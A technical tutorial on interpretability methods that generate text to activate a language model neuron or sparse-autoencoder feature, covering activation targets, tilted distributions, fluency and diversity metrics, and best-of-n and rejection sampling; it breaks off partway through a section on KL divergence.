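# Using controlled text generation to find text that activates a neuron or dictionary feature

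## Why generate text to study a feature

Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. For a language model, much of that work involves finding which texts make a single unit inside the model respond. Researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and read the passages that drew the strongest response. They can instead write new text to test the unit, or have a program write it. Such programs borrow heavily from controlled text generation, a field that aimed to make language models write on a chosen topic or in a chosen tone.

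### Neurons, the residual stream and dictionary features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes as a stack of layers around a shared channel. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Attention layers then copy information from one token's position to another's, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers compute on each position separately. Every layer reads from the shared channel, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. The residual stream is a vector, the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP layer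 and outputs one number at each token.

Neurons would be convenient things to study if each stood for one concept. Many do not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and gives each concept its own combination of neurons, that is, its own direction in the space of activations. To recover such directions, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions:

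$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, called a dictionary feature or SAE latent. The offset $b$ is constant, and the weight $f_i(x)$ is zero or positive. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights to zero on any given token. They extracted dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions from a layer of only 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 directions in detail.

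In the broad sense, a feature is any internal quantity that someone wants to explain, such as a neuron, a dictionary feature or an arbitrary direction in the residual stream. Its activation is its value at one token of a text. The subject model is the language model that contains the feature, and its weights stay frozen during the study.

Features come without labels, and researchers usually find labels for them through corpus search. They run the subject model over a large body of text, record the feature's activation at every token and keep the passages with the highest values. A person or another language model then reads those passages and writes a label. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) calls this the standard approach. It is efficient because one pass over the corpus can collect passages for thousands of features.

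### What corpus search misses

Searching a corpus for text that activates a feature can find only passages the corpus contains. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, studied a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to "i.e." and "for example". By optimizing prompts to activate the neuron, they found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that it responds more strongly to the unlikely combination "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. A corpus search would have to cover a lot of text to find the misspelling, and would probably never find some of the combinations. The combinations are informative because they suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases.

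The label a feature gets can also depend on which corpus is searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several text collections for the sentences that most activate single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people pulling documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. The average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Annotators also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for randomly drawn sentences. A readable pattern among the top passages is therefore weak evidence that the feature encodes it. The experiment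 predates *Towards Monosemanticity*, and its rates may not apply to that paper's dictionary features, which are meant to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do.

Some properties also occur together in the corpus. If every passage about some subject is in French, the top passages cannot show whether the feature tracks the subject or the language. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, describe a subtler case, in which a neuron may seem to have learned syntax only because the corpus contains no ungrammatical text to test it on.

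These faults carry over to labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Leike, Wu and colleagues had a language model write labels for neurons. They warn that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could do very poorly on text unlike the corpus. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence.

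Generated text can match a target direction more closely than text found by searching a corpus. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that drives the residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B in a requested direction. They scored each text by its cosine similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. A search through 10 million tokens reached 0.60 on average, while a single generated text reached 0.80. In a related test, each doubling of the corpus added only about 0.025 to the search's score. If that rate held, the search would need about eight doublings, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens, to match the generated text.

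Corpus search still has advantages. It shows passages across the whole range of activations, whereas optimization tends to return one extreme example, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) points out for images. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also found that an automatic labeller described dictionary features better from corpus passages than from their generated texts. And generation takes more compute with each feature studied, whereas a corpus scan takes a fixed amount. The case for generating text is therefore strongest for studying a few important features, for studying directions that no one has scanned a corpus for, and for checking labels based on corpus passages.

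### Activation maximization in image models

Researchers who study image networks had the same problem earlier and developed a technique called activation maximization. It starts from a random image, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels to increase the activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, this procedure produces noise, because most of the possible images that activate a neuron don't resemble photographs. Early remedies were hand-designed penalties, such as blurring the image at every step.

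Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the penalties with a second network. This image generator $G$ turns a short code $y$ into a realistic picture. They left the pixels alone and searched for the code whose picture most excites the target neuron $h$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left( \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \right)$$

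$\Phi_h$ is the neuron's activation, and the small second term keeps the code from growing extreme. Both networks stay fixed and only the code changes. Because $G$ can draw little besides plausible pictures, it acts as a prior that keeps the search among realistic inputs. The resulting images looked almost real, and they also helped separate properties that occur together in photographs. We can't tell from a photograph of a lawn mower on grass whether the neuron responds to the grass, but if an image optimized from scratch for that neuron contains grass, the grass probably matters.

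The images lacked variety, however. For a neuron that detects cardoons, a thistle-like plant, different random starts kept leading to a close-up of one plant on a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug &amp; Play Generative Networks*, traced this to the lack of a good prior over the codes and of any randomness in the search. They recast the task as sampling from a product of two probabilities:

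$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ is the condition it should meet. The factor $p(x)$ measures how natural the image is, and $p(y \mid x)$ how well it meets the condition. Their sampler starts from some image and repeatedly changes it by a small step $\Delta x$:

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \epsilon_3 z$$

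The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards a generic natural image, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards the condition, and the $\epsilon_3$ term adds random noise $z$ so that repeated samples differ. Setting $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to zero gives plain activation maximization, which can produce fooling images. The method is called "plug and play" because either factor can be swapped for another. The condition could be an object class, a caption or the activation of a hidden neuron.

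*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a spectrum by the strength of their prior, from unconstrained optimization to corpus search. A stronger prior gives more realistic examples, but it also brings back correlations from the prior's training data. It is then unclear which parts of a picture activate the neuron and which the generator added. The same trade-off applies to text.

### Why the image recipe fails on text

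Pixels can change gradually from green to red, but text cannot, because nothing between the words "green" and "red" is a word (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020, *What does BERT dream of?*). Embeddings are continuous, so one could optimize an embedding and then look up the nearest real token. Poerner and colleagues tried this, but the optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the closest real word, and the words they looked up activated the neurons poorly.

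In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) compared optimized inputs with single vocabulary words on 924 BERT neurons. The optimized inputs reached a mean activation of 42.5, against 1.3 for the best word. But their similarity to the nearest word was just 0.124, lower than that between "sofa" and "unit", and for 99.7% of the neurons the nearest word was not the most activating one. Baeumel and colleagues take this as a warning against explaining neurons through words. Another reading is that the optimum lies in a region no text can reach, in which case the extra activation reveals little about how the neuron behaves on text.

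Poerner and colleagues had more success with a device called the Gumbel-softmax trick. At each position in the text they kept a probability distribution $p$ over the whole vocabulary and fed the network the corresponding weighted average of word embeddings. The weights came from

$$\tilde{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{\log p + g}{\tau} \right)$$

where $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. At high temperature the input is a blend of many words, which gradient steps can adjust smoothly. As the temperature falls, the weight concentrates on a single word, so the search ends near real text.

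Poerner and colleagues tested the method on Imaginet, a small network trained on image captions, with one part that predicts the next word and another that predicts what the described scene looks like. On average, the optimized five-word strings activated neurons in both parts more strongly than the best strings found by corpus search. For one visual neuron, the best corpus string was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4, while "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" reached 64.5 (the misspelling is in the network's vocabulary). The activation ratio, which is the generated maximum divided by the corpus maximum, is therefore 1.33. It ranges from about 1.16 to 1.43 across the seven examples in the paper. Some optimized strings also corrected the impression given by corpus search. A neuron for the word "race" appeared to concern horse racing, but its optimized string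 also included motorcycles. Optimized strings for the visual neurons rarely contained words like "a" or "and", which suggests that the corpus strings included them only because captions do.

The same method was unreliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler began each run from one of the ten most activating sentences in a corpus, so the search only had to improve on a good start. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570 but turned the sentence into gibberish. Many other runs never regained their starting activation. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, though it also failed sometimes.

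To find out why, Bäuerle and Wexler checked every word in the vocabulary at one position. The best was "hands", but the falling temperature had already nearly ruled it out, leaving three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. They also found a neuron that responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the words with the most similar embeddings. A gradient helps little there because it describes the effect of a small step, and the nearest usable token is much further away. The method did comparatively well when they used it to recover a sentence from a whole layer's activations, especially in early layers. This suggests that the problem was the difficulty of the single-neuron target rather than a flaw in the code.

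Better optimization would not have been enough, because the strings from Imaginet score well on activation but are not sentences. Thompson and colleagues explain that fluent language occupies a tiny part of the space of token sequences, and optimizing for activation alone does nothing to keep the output there. A reader must then guess which of the output's oddities matter.

### A language model as the prior

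For text, a language model can take the place of the image generator. It assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens, so it can supply the factor $p(x)$ directly. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used one this way in *Plug and Play Language Models*. They cite the image work as the source of the name, the product of two factors and the gradient-based sampler, and Jason Yosinski is an author of both papers. Their method, PPLM, pairs GPT-2 with a small attribute model, which is either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. PPLM targeted topics and sentiment, whereas the image samplers could target a hidden unit.

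One can study a feature by generating text, favouring texts that activate the feature strongly and to which a language model assigns high probability. The model that generates the candidate texts is called the generator. It may be the subject model, a copy of it or another model.

The simplest method is to generate many texts and keep those with the highest activation. In a variant, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows a language model passages that activate a dictionary feature and asks it for new ones. PPLM uses gradients to adjust the generator's hidden states before it picks each token. FUDGE estimates from an unfinished text how the finished one will score and reweights the next-token probabilities accordingly. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial texts in parallel, dropping weak ones and duplicating promising ones. Token-swap search, which Thompson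 and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues have applied to internal features, improves a prompt by replacing its tokens one at a time. Energy-based sampling scores each complete text on fluency and activation combined, then revises it through random changes that favour better scores. Reinforcement learning does most of its computation in advance, by training a generator to write activating text on request, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues did for directions in the residual stream.

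## Turning an activation into a generation target

These methods all compare texts, so they need a single score for each text. But a feature has a value at every token, and for a dictionary feature most of those values are zero. Before starting a search, the researcher has to choose how to combine the values into one score, what will guide the search when they are all zero, and how much fluency to give up for a higher activation.

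### From tokens to a whole text

Write $a_t(x)$ for the activation at token $t$ of a text $x$ with $n$ tokens. The usual choices are the last value, the highest value and the average:

$$f_{\text{last}}(x) = a_n(x), \qquad f_{\max}(x) = \max_t a_t(x), \qquad f_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t(x)$$

Suppose the activations are 0, 0, 6, 0 in one four-token text and 4, 4, 4, 4 in another. The first text scores higher on maximum activation (6 versus 4), but the second scores higher on last-token activation (4 versus 0) and mean activation (4 versus 1.5).

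Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation at the last token, which gives the search a fixed position to target, with the whole text as context. This works badly for a method that can only add tokens at the end, because each addition changes which token is measured. In their hypothetical example, a feature responds only to the token "foo". A search that only appends must end on "foo" at each step, so it drifts towards "foo foo foo" when improving the words before a single "foo" might have worked better. Their own search can also insert tokens in the middle.

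De Schamphelaere and colleagues use the maximum activation across a text's tokens. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Later text therefore cannot lower the maximum, and the rest of the passage can be ordinary prose. But a longer text has more chances to contain a high value, so fair comparisons need texts of similar length. The maximum also passes a gradient back only from the token with the highest activation. For their gradient-guided baseline searches, De Schamphelaere and colleagues replaced it with a smoothed version that partly accounts for the other tokens.

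The mean rewards a text for activating the feature throughout, which may suit a feature that tracks the language of a whole paragraph. If the feature responds to one word, though, repeating that word is an easy way to raise the mean. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried both the mean and the maximum as targets on dictionary features of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and found that the mean worked worse. The choice of target also changed which of two token-swap searches did better, one with a fluency term or one without. With the maximum as target and score, the search without the term won on 6.3% of features. With the mean, it won on 68.4%, even though both comparisons counted only texts within the same range of fluency scores. Some of its texts combined a high mean with unusually predictable wording. Repetition would produce that pattern, although Graham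 and colleagues do not name it as the cause.

Avoiding the mean does not rule out repetition. The blog post *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* reports that many of the highest-scoring texts for a "quite" feature mostly repeated the word.

When a target combines two features, we also have to choose where to measure them. *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* describes a search for text that activates a legalization feature and a Wonder Woman feature at the same token. A handwritten sentence about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis activated both, but at different tokens. It would count as a success if each feature's maximum were taken separately across the text. The two activations also have to be combined into one score, and a plain sum gives activations of 8 and 0 the same score as 4 and 4. The post instead used $(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1})^{10}$, which gives 8 for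 the first pair and 4,096 for the second, so text that neglects one feature scores poorly.

### When the feature reads zero

An SAE computes each dictionary feature's activation from the residual stream vector $h_t$, using a direction $w$ and an offset $b$:

$$a_t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w \cdot h_t(x) + b\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE's encoder uses the direction $w$ to measure the feature. This direction can differ from $d_i$, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation vector.

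The cut-off at zero gives a search no signal while the feature is inactive. Graham and colleagues chose features that fire on between 0.001% and 2% of tokens. At the bottom of that range, at most one 50-token corpus passage in 2,000 would contain a token that activates the feature, so a search that starts from ordinary text will nearly always start at zero. Small changes to the input then leave the activation at zero, so the gradient is zero too. Ranking texts by activation also fails, because a text just below the cut-off gets the same score as one unrelated to the feature.

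Some SAEs have stricter cut-offs. The TopK type in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps only the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the others to zero. A change to the text can raise a feature's underlying value but leave its activation at zero, because $k$ other features have higher values. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use a related type in their evaluation, in which a feature fires only if its value exceeds a learned threshold of about 1.58. This is less of a problem for neurons in models such as Pythia-12B, whose smooth activation function has no hard cut-off.

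The simplest remedy is to use the value before the cut-off, $w \cdot h_t + b$, as the target. This value can be negative, changes whenever the text changes, and distinguishes texts that nearly activate the neuron or feature from texts that are far from doing so. A milder version adds a constant before applying ReLU, as *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* describes for pairs of features. Values slightly below zero then give a gradient, but values far below zero still do not.

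Another remedy is to aim at the cosine similarity between $h_t$ and the feature's direction. The dot product of two vectors is their cosine multiplied by their lengths, so De Schamphelaere and colleagues can write the activation as

$$a_t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos(w, h_t)\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h_t\rVert + b\right)$$

For a fixed length of $h_t$, a higher cosine means a higher activation once the feature is above the cut-off. The cosine has the same scale for every direction, and it works for directions that have no offset or threshold. But it ignores the length of $h_t$, so a high cosine does not prove that the feature fired. For example, with $\lVert w\rVert = 1$, $b = -10$ and a cosine of 0.2, the activation is $16 - 10 = 6$ if $h_t$ has length 80. If $h_t$ has length 40, the sum is $8 - 10 = -2$ and the activation is zero.

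Residual stream vectors also share a component, which can raise the cosine between largely unrelated texts. When the target is an activation recorded from a passage, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report a centred cosine, calculated after subtracting the average activation from both vectors. One of their token-swap baselines scored 0.034 higher than another on the raw cosine, but the centred cosine showed no clear difference between them.

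Values below the cut-off are a noisy guide. Cardoso and colleagues point out that dictionary directions overlap and that the resulting interference matters most at low activations. A rising value may therefore come from another feature whose direction overlaps with the target's. It makes sense to guide generation with the underlying value or the cosine while the feature is inactive, but to report the actual activation at the end.

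### The tilted distribution

A score for activation still has to be weighed against fluency. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a language model gives to the text $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the activation score. The tilted distribution reweights the model's texts by the exponential of their activation:

$$\pi_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p(x')\, e^{\beta f(x')}$$

Each extra unit of activation multiplies a text's relative probability by $e^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength. At $\beta = 0$, the model's own distribution is unchanged. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tilted distribution is the product of two factors from the image work, with the exponential as the condition. Another reason to use it is that, of all distributions with the same average activation, it is the closest to $p$ as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

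*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) treats many kinds of controlled generation as sampling from a distribution of this form. Its targets are properties of the finished text, such as the sentiment of a review. The same mathematics applies to an activation, but the paper's experiments do not test that use.

A toy example shows how the tilt behaves. Imagine a language model that can write only four texts, A to D, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001 and activations 0, 2, 5 and 8. At $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by $e^{f(x)}$ gives

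$$0.9 \times 1 = 0.900, \quad 0.09 \times 7.39 = 0.665, \quad 0.009 \times 148.4 = 1.336, \quad 0.001 \times 2981 = 2.981$$

The total, $Z$, is 5.882. Text D therefore has probability $2.981 / 5.882 = 0.51$, up from 0.001 under the original model. The table gives the results for several strengths.

| Text | Activation | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
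| A | 0 | 0.900 | 0.688 | 0.153 | 0.0001 |
| B | 2 | 0.090 | 0.187 | 0.113 | 0.0005 |
| C | 5 | 0.009 | 0.084 | 0.227 | 0.022 |
| D | 8 | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.507 | 0.978 |
| Average activation | | 0.23 | 1.13 | 5.42 | 7.93 |

At $\beta = 1$ a sampler still returns all four texts fairly often, so a reader would see weak, medium and strong examples. At $\beta = 2$ about 98% of samples are text D. The average activation rises by less than half, from 5.42 to 7.93, and the samples lose nearly all their variety.

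Sampling from the tilted distribution is different from finding its most probable text, which is the text that maximizes $\log p(x) + \beta f(x)$. In the toy example, the most probable text is A when $\beta$ is below about 0.85 and D when it is above, so it is never B or C. At $\beta = 0.5$, maximizing returns A, which does not activate the feature at all, while 31% of samples do activate it. Maximizing at many values of $\beta$ therefore cannot replace sampling, because the result can jump from a text that doesn't activate the feature to one that activates it strongly, skipping everything in between.

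The token-swap search of Thompson and colleagues maximizes the activation minus $\lambda$ times the text's average cross-entropy, which is $-\log p(x)/n$. Multiplying this objective by $n/\lambda$ gives $\log p(x) + (n/\lambda) f(x)$ without changing which text scores highest, so the search looks for the peak of a tilted distribution with $\beta = n/\lambda$. Thompson and colleagues used 12-token prompts and values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10, which correspond to values of $\beta$ from 120 down to 1.2. Because $\beta$ grows with $n$, the same $\lambda$ gives activation more weight in a longer text. *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* warns that searches of this kind find peaks and do not sample prompts in line with the model's distribution.

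Sampling is harder because $Z$ is a sum over all possible texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. Comparing two finished texts doesn't require computing $Z$, since it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. But generating a text one token at a time is still difficult, because the correct probability for the next token depends on how strongly every possible ending would activate the feature.

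A strength chosen for one feature may not suit another. Cardoso and colleagues note that activations differ in size from feature to feature and tend to be larger in later layers. At the same $\beta$, doubling an activation from 0.5 to 1 adds much less reward than doubling one from 50 to 100. Dividing each feature's activation by its highest value in a corpus puts features on a comparable scale.

### Scoring the finished text

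Several methods alter the generator's internal state while it writes. De Schamphelaere and colleagues, for example, add the target direction to their generator's residual stream. Activations measured during writing would then partly reflect the alteration. The clean re-read avoids this by passing only the finished text through the unmodified subject model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues score their texts this way, adding only a filler token at the start to absorb attention that would otherwise fall on the first real word.

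The re-read also leaves out the generator's prompt, because a whale feature might otherwise activate in response to an instruction to write about whales rather than the generated text. Corpus passages should also be re-read alone, since a feature that activates on a passage within its document may not activate on the passage by itself. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues collected corpus passages as training examples, they kept only those that still activated the feature when read alone.

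Retokenizing generated text can change its tokens. A search that edits tokens may produce "exam" followed by "ple", while the subject model's tokenizer encodes the same letters as the single token "example". The feature may respond to the two tokens but not to the single one. De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore retokenize each generated text, and in their token-swap baselines they accept a candidate only if converting its tokens to text and back leaves them unchanged.

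The re-read needs only text, so the generator and the subject model can be different models. A separate model can also judge fluency, in which case the probability $p$ comes from one model and the activation $f$ from another. Thompson and colleagues found that judging fluency with a larger model takes more compute but gave texts that people understood better.

Using gradients restricts the choice of the other model. A gradient from the subject model forms a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry estimates the effect of putting that token in that position. If the other model tokenizes text differently, the rows no longer line up and the same column may stand for a different token. Thompson and colleagues therefore require both models to share a tokenization. Methods that use only scores can decode the text from one model and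 tokenize it again for the other, though an unfinished text may end mid-word.

### Measuring the results

Cardoso and colleagues apply the activation ratio, the generated maximum divided by the corpus maximum, to dictionary features. They also report an activation rank, which places the generated text among the 15 distinct corpus passages that activate the feature most. The rank runs from 1, if the generated text activates the feature more than all 15, to 16, if it exceeds none of them. Both measures depend on the corpus, because adding text to it can raise its maximum but never lower it. *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* took its GPT-2 maxima from about 3 million tokens, while Thompson and colleagues searched 500 million for one neuron. Ratios based on corpora of such different sizes are not comparable.

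The activation and the corpus maximum it is divided by must also be measured in the same way. If they are, no corpus passage can score above 1. Graham and colleagues report some corpus passages with normalized activations as high as 35.4, so the recorded maximum and the new measurement must have come from different conditions. A few values like that can distort an average.

For arbitrary directions, Thompson and colleagues measure how many standard deviations a generated prompt's score lies above the average for 1,024 prompts of random tokens. This corrects for some directions being much easier to activate than others.

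The firing rate is the share of features that at least one of $k$ generated texts activates above the threshold. It means little without $k$, since in the evaluation by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, the share of features that never fired fell from 11.3% with eight texts to 6.5% with 64. The rate also doesn't distinguish features barely above the threshold from strongly active ones, so it complements the activation ratio.

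Cross-entropy, the usual measure of fluency, is the average surprise of a language model at each token:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $x_i$. Lower cross-entropy means more predictable text. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^{\mathrm{CE}}$. Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token extracts from the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treat prompts below about 6 as reasonably natural. Longer texts tend to have lower values because later tokens have more context.

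Repetitive text can score well on this measure without being fluent. Suppose a model assigns a surprise of 9 to the first "quite" in a text, 3 to the second, and 0.5 to each of the next ten. The average is 1.4, far lower than for normal prose. Graham and colleagues therefore compare only texts whose average is between 3 and 9. The upper limit is lenient, since a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. In the Gemma experiments of *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature*, the fluency penalty also favoured fragments such as "increa" and "secon" as opening tokens, because the model gave them high probability at the start of a text. The remedy was to begin each prompt with the usual marker for a user's turn in a chat.

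Human judgements give some support for using cross-entropy. In a study by Graham and colleagues, five annotators rated 80 sentences, and their ratings closely followed cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94. However, the sentences came from a task of rewriting a line in a short story. The agreement may be weaker for texts written to activate a feature, where repetition is more likely.

Fluency scores apply to one text at a time, so variety needs its own measures. An $n$-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the distinct $n$-gram score is the number of different $n$-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number. Eight copies of a ten-token sentence without internal repeats contain 72 two-token runs, but only nine different ones, so the score is 0.125. The score detects copying but not paraphrase, because eight rewordings of one idea can score close to 1. It also tends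 to fall as the amount of text grows, so scores should be compared only between sets of similar size.

The Vendi score estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. For $k$ texts, one builds a $k \times k$ table $K$ of their pairwise similarities, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself. If $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_k$ are the eigenvalues of $K/k$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nu_i \log \nu_i\right)$$

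Eight identical texts score 1, and eight wholly dissimilar ones score 8. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38. If the four toy texts have nothing in common, their probabilities can replace the eigenvalues, and the score is 1.43 at $\beta = 0$, 3.37 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.12 at $\beta = 2$. A moderate tilt increases variety because text A no longer dominates, but a stronger tilt leaves almost no variety.

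De Schamphelaere and colleagues compute similarities from sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning. Texts about different subjects can then count as varied even if the same word activates the feature in all of them. Both measures of variety are informative only for texts that activate the feature, because random text would also score well on them.

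## Writing many candidates and keeping the best

Choosing each token so that the finished text follows the tilted distribution is hard, but scoring a finished text takes only one pass through the subject model. The simplest methods therefore let a language model write whole texts as it normally would and select among them afterwards. These methods need no gradients, so the generator can be a commercial model available only through an API.

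### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

Best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ texts from the generator.
2. Compute each text's activation score $f(x)$ with a clean re-read.
3. Keep the text with the highest score.

The number $n$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the tilted distribution. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so doubling every activation doesn't change which candidate is kept, and the same $n$ can be used for features whose activations differ greatly in size.

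Suppose the toy language model, which can write only texts A to D, writes $n = 100$ candidates. Text D produces the strongest activation, so it is kept if it appears at least once, which has probability $1 - 0.999^{100} = 0.095$. Text C is kept if it appears and D does not, which has probability $0.999^{100} - 0.99^{100} = 0.539$. The table compares these results with a tilted distribution that has nearly the same average activation.

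| Text | Activation | Language model | Best-of-100 | Tilted, $\beta = 0.88$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.900 | 0.00003 | 0.273 |
| B | 2 | 0.090 | 0.366 | 0.159 |
| C | 5 | 0.009 | 0.539 | 0.222 |
| D | 8 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.346 |
| Average activation | | 0.23 | 4.19 | 4.20 |

Best-of-100 almost never returns the inactive text A, but it also returns D much less often than the tilt does. Suppose D had an activation of 800 instead of 8. The tilted distribution would then return D almost every time, while best-of-100 would still return it only 9.5% of the time, because it can only return a text that is among the 100 it drew. This keeps best-of-100 from returning the same extreme text over and over, but also makes it bad at finding such a text.

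Rejection sampling draws from the tilted distribution exactly:

1. Choose a bound $F$ that is at least as high as the activation of any text the generator can write.
2. Draw a text $x$ from the language model.
3. Accept it with probability $e^{\beta (f(x) - F)}$. Otherwise discard it and return to step 2.

The method draws and keeps each text at a rate proportional to $p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}$, so the kept texts follow the tilted distribution. It keeps a fraction $Z e^{-\beta F}$ of all draws. In the toy example with $\beta = 1$ and $F = 8$, that fraction is $5.882 / 2981$, or about one text in 507.

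The bound $F$ is hard to choose in practice. If we set $F = 5$ in the toy, the formula gives D an acceptance probability of about 20, which is impossible. Capping it at 1 lets the algorithm run, but D then makes up 5% of the output instead of the correct 51%. Setting $F$ too high keeps the output correct but wastes draws. With $F = 10$, each accepted text takes about 3,700 draws. Nobody knows the true maximum for a real feature, and the highest activation in a corpus is not a safe substitute. De Schamphelaere and colleagues exceeded it on 30% of dictionary features using eight texts per feature from their trained generator. Cosine similarity does have a known bound of 1, but if the best text reaches only 0.8, using that bound multiplies the number of draws by $e^{0.2\beta}$.

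A cruder rule that needs no bound accepts every text whose activation exceeds a fixed threshold. The accepted texts follow exactly the language model's own distribution restricted to texts that activate the feature above it, so strong and weak examples appear in their natural proportions. The average number of texts generated per accepted text depends only on how often the activation exceeds the threshold.

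### The cost of a rare feature

Suppose that a feature fires on 1 token in 100,000 and that the generator writes text much like the corpus. A 32-token sample then contains a hit with probability

$$q = 1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{32} \approx 0.00032$$

The chance of at least one hit in $n$ samples is $1 - (1 - q)^n$. Setting this to 0.9 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - q)} \approx 7{,}200$$

That is about 230,000 tokens for a 90% chance of at least one hit. A feature that fires on 2% of tokens would need only four samples. Both figures assume that hits are scattered independently. If the rarer feature fires in runs of ten tokens, far fewer samples contain a hit, and the number of samples needed rises above 50,000.

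The one hit will probably be weak, too. If generated text and corpus text come from the same distribution, every token is equally likely to have the highest activation, so the maximum over $M$ generated tokens exceeds the maximum over an $N$-token corpus with probability $M/(M+N)$. For 230,000 generated tokens and a corpus of 10 million, that is about 2%. Unguided sampling is therefore equivalent to a corpus search, but takes extra compute to generate the text.

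An experiment by De Schamphelaere and colleagues is consistent with this. Their targets were 486 activations recorded from web text. The untrained model wrote eight texts with no information about the target, and the best of them reached an average centred cosine of 0.18. A search through 10 million tokens reached 0.57. The search's score rose by about 0.025 with each doubling of the corpus. At that rate, a corpus of a few hundred tokens, about the length of eight short texts, would score roughly 0.2. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that the unguided texts did about as well as a corpus search of the same size.

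### Why larger batches help less and less

A larger batch raises the winning activation and also moves the output further from the language model. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that movement in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n, the divergence from the language model is at most

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

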